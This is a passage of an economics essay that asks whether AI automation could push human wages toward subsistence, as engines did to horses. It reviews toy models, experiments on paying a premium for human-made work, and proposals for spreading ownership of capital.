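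He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal estimates, not outputs of the model, and they concern only wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people have other sources of income, such as investments.

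The economist Phil Trammell shows that the effect on wages depends heavily on how scarce land and other resources are. To people who ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, he answers that the kilowatt-hour would then be very valuable, since it could produce as much as the person does. Even perfect substitutes for workers can leave wages unchanged if the economy can expand without running short of anything. Trammell considers the drag from natural resources weak at present, because their owners receive a fairly small share of output. Barnett's long-run argument holds only if that share grows.

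### A race between tools and full automation

Wages can fall even if land never runs short. The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows this with a toy model in the comments, in which there are two ways to produce the same good:

Output = A_h L^a K_h^(1−a) + A_r K_r

The first term is what people produce with tools. L is the number of workers, K_h is the capital they work with, and A_h is their productivity. The second term is what fully automated production yields, using capital K_r without workers, at productivity A_r. Owners can put their capital to either use.

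They will move it until an extra unit adds the same output in both places, which happens when (1−a) A_h (L/K_h)^a = A_r. Rearranging gives the capital behind each worker:

K_h/L = [(1−a) A_h/A_r]^(1/a)

If full automation improves faster than people with tools, this amount shrinks. The wage is the output one more worker adds, a A_h (K_h/L)^(1−a), so it is proportional to A_h (A_h/A_r)^((1−a)/a). The wage holds steady only if A_h grows at (1−a) times the rate of A_r.

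If a is two-thirds, its conventional value, the wage grows at about 1.5 times the growth rate of A_h, minus half the growth rate of A_r. The table shows the results when A_r grows by 10 per cent a year.

| Yearly growth of A_h | Yearly change in the wage |
|---|---|
| 1% | falls about 3.5% |
| 2% | falls about 2% |
| 3.3% | steady |
| 10% | rises about 10% |

In the 2 per cent case, people become more productive with any given set of tools every year, but their pay still falls because investors move capital to full automation. The capital behind each worker shrinks by about 11 per cent a year, halving roughly every six years. A wage that starts at four times subsistence would fall to subsistence in about seventy years, or in little more than a decade if A_r grew by 30 per cent a year instead.

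In the model, people can use technology and capital, as Tabarrok argues, but someone must find it worthwhile to supply them with the capital. The LessWrong author guesses that the horse's equivalent of A_h barely changed between 1910 and 1960. If so, any improvement in tractors would have lowered what a horse could earn. For people, A_h has grown by 1 or 2 per cent a year, and AI tools designed to assist them could raise that rate. The author also mentions policy as a way to help.

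Trammell analyses a nearly identical model and concludes that more capital may not raise wages when owners can move capital away from workers. He notes that economists tend to assume wages must rise if capital complements labour even slightly and land is not a constraint, which is true when all capital is alike. In an exchange with Barnett, Trammell said that the possibility of capital moving away from workers might make him the more pessimistic of the two about wages.

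In both versions, full automation has no effect on wages until it offers a better return than equipping people. Until then, all capital goes into tools for workers, and wages rise as those tools accumulate and improve. Two centuries of rising wages therefore don't rule out a later fall.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all workers are alike, their number is fixed, competition sets their pay, and capital moves freely between uses. If workers differ, full automation could raise pay for one kind while doing nothing for another who can't switch jobs, as Trammell shows in a separate example. The model also has only one good. Wages are measured in that good, so the model already counts the benefit of cheaper products, but people and machines can't specialise in different ones. It also assumes that customers don't care who made the good. If buyers wanted some things specifically from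 people, those things could become more expensive as everything else became cheap, and wages could rise with them.

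## Would people still pay for people, and can they protect themselves?

Customers sometimes insist on having a person do the work, but they almost never cared whether a horse or an engine did it. A household that wanted coal delivered had no reason to insist on a horse.

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee rely on this difference in their reply to Leontief. They argue that people are protected because only other people can satisfy some wants. Audiences go to plays and matches to see human ability, and regulars choose a bar partly for its hospitality. They reject the argument that unlimited wants are enough to keep people in work, since demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century and horses gained nothing. Automated mines, farms and factories could likewise meet a growing demand for goods with hardly any workers.

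They also pointed to work that machines could not yet do, and expected it to protect people for at least a decade, which has now passed. Their physical examples, such as clearing a restaurant table, have probably held up better than mental ones such as coming up with useful new ideas. Even in 2015 they saw "a real possibility" that the two kinds of work together would not provide enough demand for labour.

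### Where the saved money goes

*You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) is an essay by Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, based on his own working paper. It uses Leontief's input-output method to trace each purchase back through its suppliers and add up the human work involved. A cup of coffee, for example, includes the work of a barista, a roaster, a trucker and a farmer. Human work disappears only if no purchase involves any of it at any stage. When automation makes something cheaper, buyers have money left over, and they may spend some of it on things that still need people.

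American consumer spending has so far shifted towards services, which pay out more of their value to workers than physical goods do. Most of it went on goods in 1929, and about two-thirds now goes on services. Albrecht also finds that the industries that buy the most software pay 67 per cent of their value added to workers, against 55 per cent in those that buy the least. But most of that software needed people to use it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of a general substitute for human labour. Demand for a product can also run out. Albrecht cites James Bessen's finding that power looms made cloth so cheap that textile employment rose for decades, until buyers had enough cloth and further automation cut jobs.

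To show how hard it is to reach zero, Albrecht supposes that AI removes all the labour from 85 per cent of spending. The other 15 per cent goes to things such as elder care, surgery and live performance, with labour making up at least 30 per cent of their value. The labour share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but he assumed both figures. If only 5 per cent of spending went to such things, the labour share would be 1.5 per cent.

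Labour's share today is about 60 per cent. For total pay to stay level at a share of 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold. That would take 88 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or 27 years at 10 per cent. Albrecht is right that pay can rise while labour's share falls, but in his example this happens only if the economy grows fast enough to offset the fall.

Zero is also an extreme threshold, and even demand for horses never fell that far. Albrecht's accounting is a good reply to people who expect all human work to disappear, but it doesn't rule out wages too low to live on.

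### Will buyers pay more for a person?

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, gives a reason to expect growth in spending on the "relational sector", which consists of goods and services that are worth more because a person is involved. In a June 2026 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, he said this makes a worker different from a horse, because buyers cared only about what the horse produced, so an engine could replace it without making the product less valuable. Imas said his argument fails if replacing people lowers the product's value too little, or in too few jobs.

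He and Graelin Mandel tested the idea by asking people to bid real money for an art print. Each participant saw one description, in which either a person or AI had made the print, and it was either the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of the human-made print and 21 per cent to the value of the AI-made one. (On the podcast Imas said that it made no difference for AI art, which doesn't match the figure in his essay.)

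These percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not how much more people pay for human work. If a human-made print and an AI-made print were each worth $100 as one of 500 copies, the human-made print would be worth $144 as the only copy and the AI-made print $121. Imas thinks the same preference extends to nurses, teachers and childcare workers, whose attention is part of what people pay for, but the experiment covered only art.

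Other studies give mixed results. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same paintings lower after hearing that AI had made them. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But people don't always act on such preferences. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people how much money and work they would give to finish reading a short story labelled as human- or AI-written. According to Stuff (2025), participants offered as much for the AI-labelled story, although almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for it. The label may have mattered less than it did for a unique print because a story is easy to copy whoever wrote it.

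Imas also expects that if AI makes people richer, they will spend a larger share of their money on what other people do for them. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of past shifts in spending between sectors, and price changes the rest.

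### New goods, limited time and other scarce things

Phil Trammell, whose work on wages and land came up earlier, doubts that this will keep labour's share high. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, he first shows that even a mild taste for human services could be enough. Suppose that people's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

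Satisfaction = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here e is about 2.718, and N is the most satisfaction people could get from the existing machine-made goods, however much of them was made. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit adds, which is e^(−K/N) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. The table shows the share of all spending that goes to human services when L is 1.

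| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share if N stays at 10 | Labour's share if N grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people have so much of everything machines make that they hardly value getting more, and they spend nearly all their money on human services. Trammell expects something closer to the right-hand column, because AI can invent new goods that people want, which raises N. Human services don't become cheaper in that column, since one unit of them still buys the same quantity of machine-made goods. Labour's share falls because everything else grows. Trammell says his argument is about labour's share, and that wages could rise.

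He compares human services to Coca-Cola. If the only alternative had been more 7Up, drinkers would have tired of it and paid more for Coke. Instead, companies invented other drinks, and original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend that income on cars and smartphones, and singers still receive almost none of it.

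The time that human services take is a more direct threat to wages. A concert or a conversation takes an evening that the customer could spend on something else, and that evening becomes more valuable as machine-made entertainment improves. If customers would refuse a service even for free, nobody can earn a wage by providing it. Trammell notes that people who prefer driverless taxis would not switch to a human driver even if the ride were free.

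Human services also compete with other things that machines can't easily multiply, such as natural beaches, patented products and minerals. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American output. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 per cent of national output. Live performance can still be a good business. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million people went to Live Nation shows in 2025 and that the company's revenue passed $25 billion. But live performance would have to grow enormously to support much of the workforce.

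Imas replies that performers are the wrong example. A doctor whose paperwork and diagnoses are automated might still have a job explaining the results and comforting the patient. By his count, care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell answers that such work has stayed human mainly because no machine could do it. If so, a nurse's pay today is partly for skill and partly for being human, and only the second part would remain if a machine had the same skill. Imas says economists lack the data to separate the two. To do so, they would need to ask patients how much more they would pay for the same treatment if a person did one part of it.

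### Buyers need an income

Having a job is different from having a livelihood. A job can pay too little to live on, and a pensioner can live well without one. Even if buyers like human services, workers who have lost their wages can't afford to buy them from one another. If only the owners of machines have money to spend, many people may end up competing to serve a few customers.

Joshua Gans argued on Digitopoly that people, unlike horses, are also useful as consumers. If someone without a job values a product at more than it costs a robot to make, leaving that person without money wastes a chance to trade. Gans expected government to give the unemployed an income, because businesses and consumers would both gain.

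Readers replied that a person with ten cents can't offer more than ten cents for anything, however much they want it. They also saw a collective action problem, since all firms might benefit if workers had money to spend, but each would prefer that other firms provide it.

Firms as a group don't necessarily need those customers either. Imas finds that lost wages would shrink the whole economy only if rich owners neither spent nor invested their extra income, which is improbable. If they invest it in data centres, for example, output can keep growing while people without wages buy very little. This makes a slump seem less likely, but it weakens Gans's argument that businesses would want to support the unemployed out of self-interest.

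Gans also questioned the assumption that capitalists would own the machines. Suppose a robot produces $60,000 a year alone and $70,000 with a worker to run it. If the firm owns the robot, the firm gets $60,000 and the worker gets nothing. If the worker owns it, the worker might keep $40,000 and leave $30,000 for the firm that hires them both. Owning the robot is then worth $40,000 a year to the worker but only $30,000 to the firm, so the worker should be willing to pay more for it. Gans's real example is the washing machine, which usually belongs to the household that once did its washing by hand.

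The worker's advantage in this example is the $10,000 they add to the robot's output. If the robot does just as well alone, and the worker's share stays at $40,000, owning it is worth $40,000 to either side. Who owns it then depends on who can afford it, as several of Gans's readers objected. Workers are most likely to own the machines while their work still adds to the machines' output.

### Capital, votes and revolt

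Brynjolfsson and McAfee list three protections that horses lacked: people can own capital, vote and revolt. Individuals own all private wealth in capitalist societies, either directly or through institutions such as pension funds, so they could in principle replace lost wages with income from machines. But ownership is very unequal. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. They also cite Credit Suisse's estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014.

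Voters can spread ownership more widely, and Alaska has done so on a small scale. The state puts part of its oil revenue into a fund, set up in 1976, and pays eligible residents a yearly dividend. Alaskans voted two to one for the constitutional amendment that created the fund. In 2014 the dividend was $1,884, far too little to live on. At a return of 4 per cent, paying $20,000 a year would take $500,000 of capital per person.

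Imas worries that if people depend on a government cheque for basic needs, whoever is in power can take it away. He sees an advantage in universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares of their own. But shares take time to produce an income, and someone has to choose the right companies. Trammell suggests that a government could raise money through a broad tax, buy shares in AI companies and hand them out. People would still need political power, because they would rely on courts and governments to protect their shares.

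Leontief joked that if horses could have voted, they could have secured themselves a pasture. Brynjolfsson and McAfee likewise expect voters to demand help, perhaps including limits on technologies that destroy jobs, and warn that people who feel ignored may rebel. But the power of votes and revolts may depend on people's labour being needed. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, governments and companies have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

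A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. A government that collects its taxes from automated companies has less to fear from a strike, and if it has robot police, it no longer has to worry that officers will refuse to act against a crowd. Trammell told Patel that he expects even jobs such as legislator and judge to be reserved for people only temporarily, because more efficient political systems run by AI would probably out-compete the others.

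Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that people's political power depends on their labour. Most do no paid work, yet they vote, and governments keep paying them. But those governments still depend on workers, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has yet shown that voters keep their influence when hardly anyone's work is needed. If labour does give people political power, their best chance of securing a share of the income from machines is before their wages collapse.

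Slow displacement might not prompt action in time. Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would count as a national emergency, and points to how quickly governments spent money during the Covid pandemic. Replacing American telephone operators, by contrast, took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940. Most found other work, though at lower pay, so no sudden wave of unemployment forced a response.
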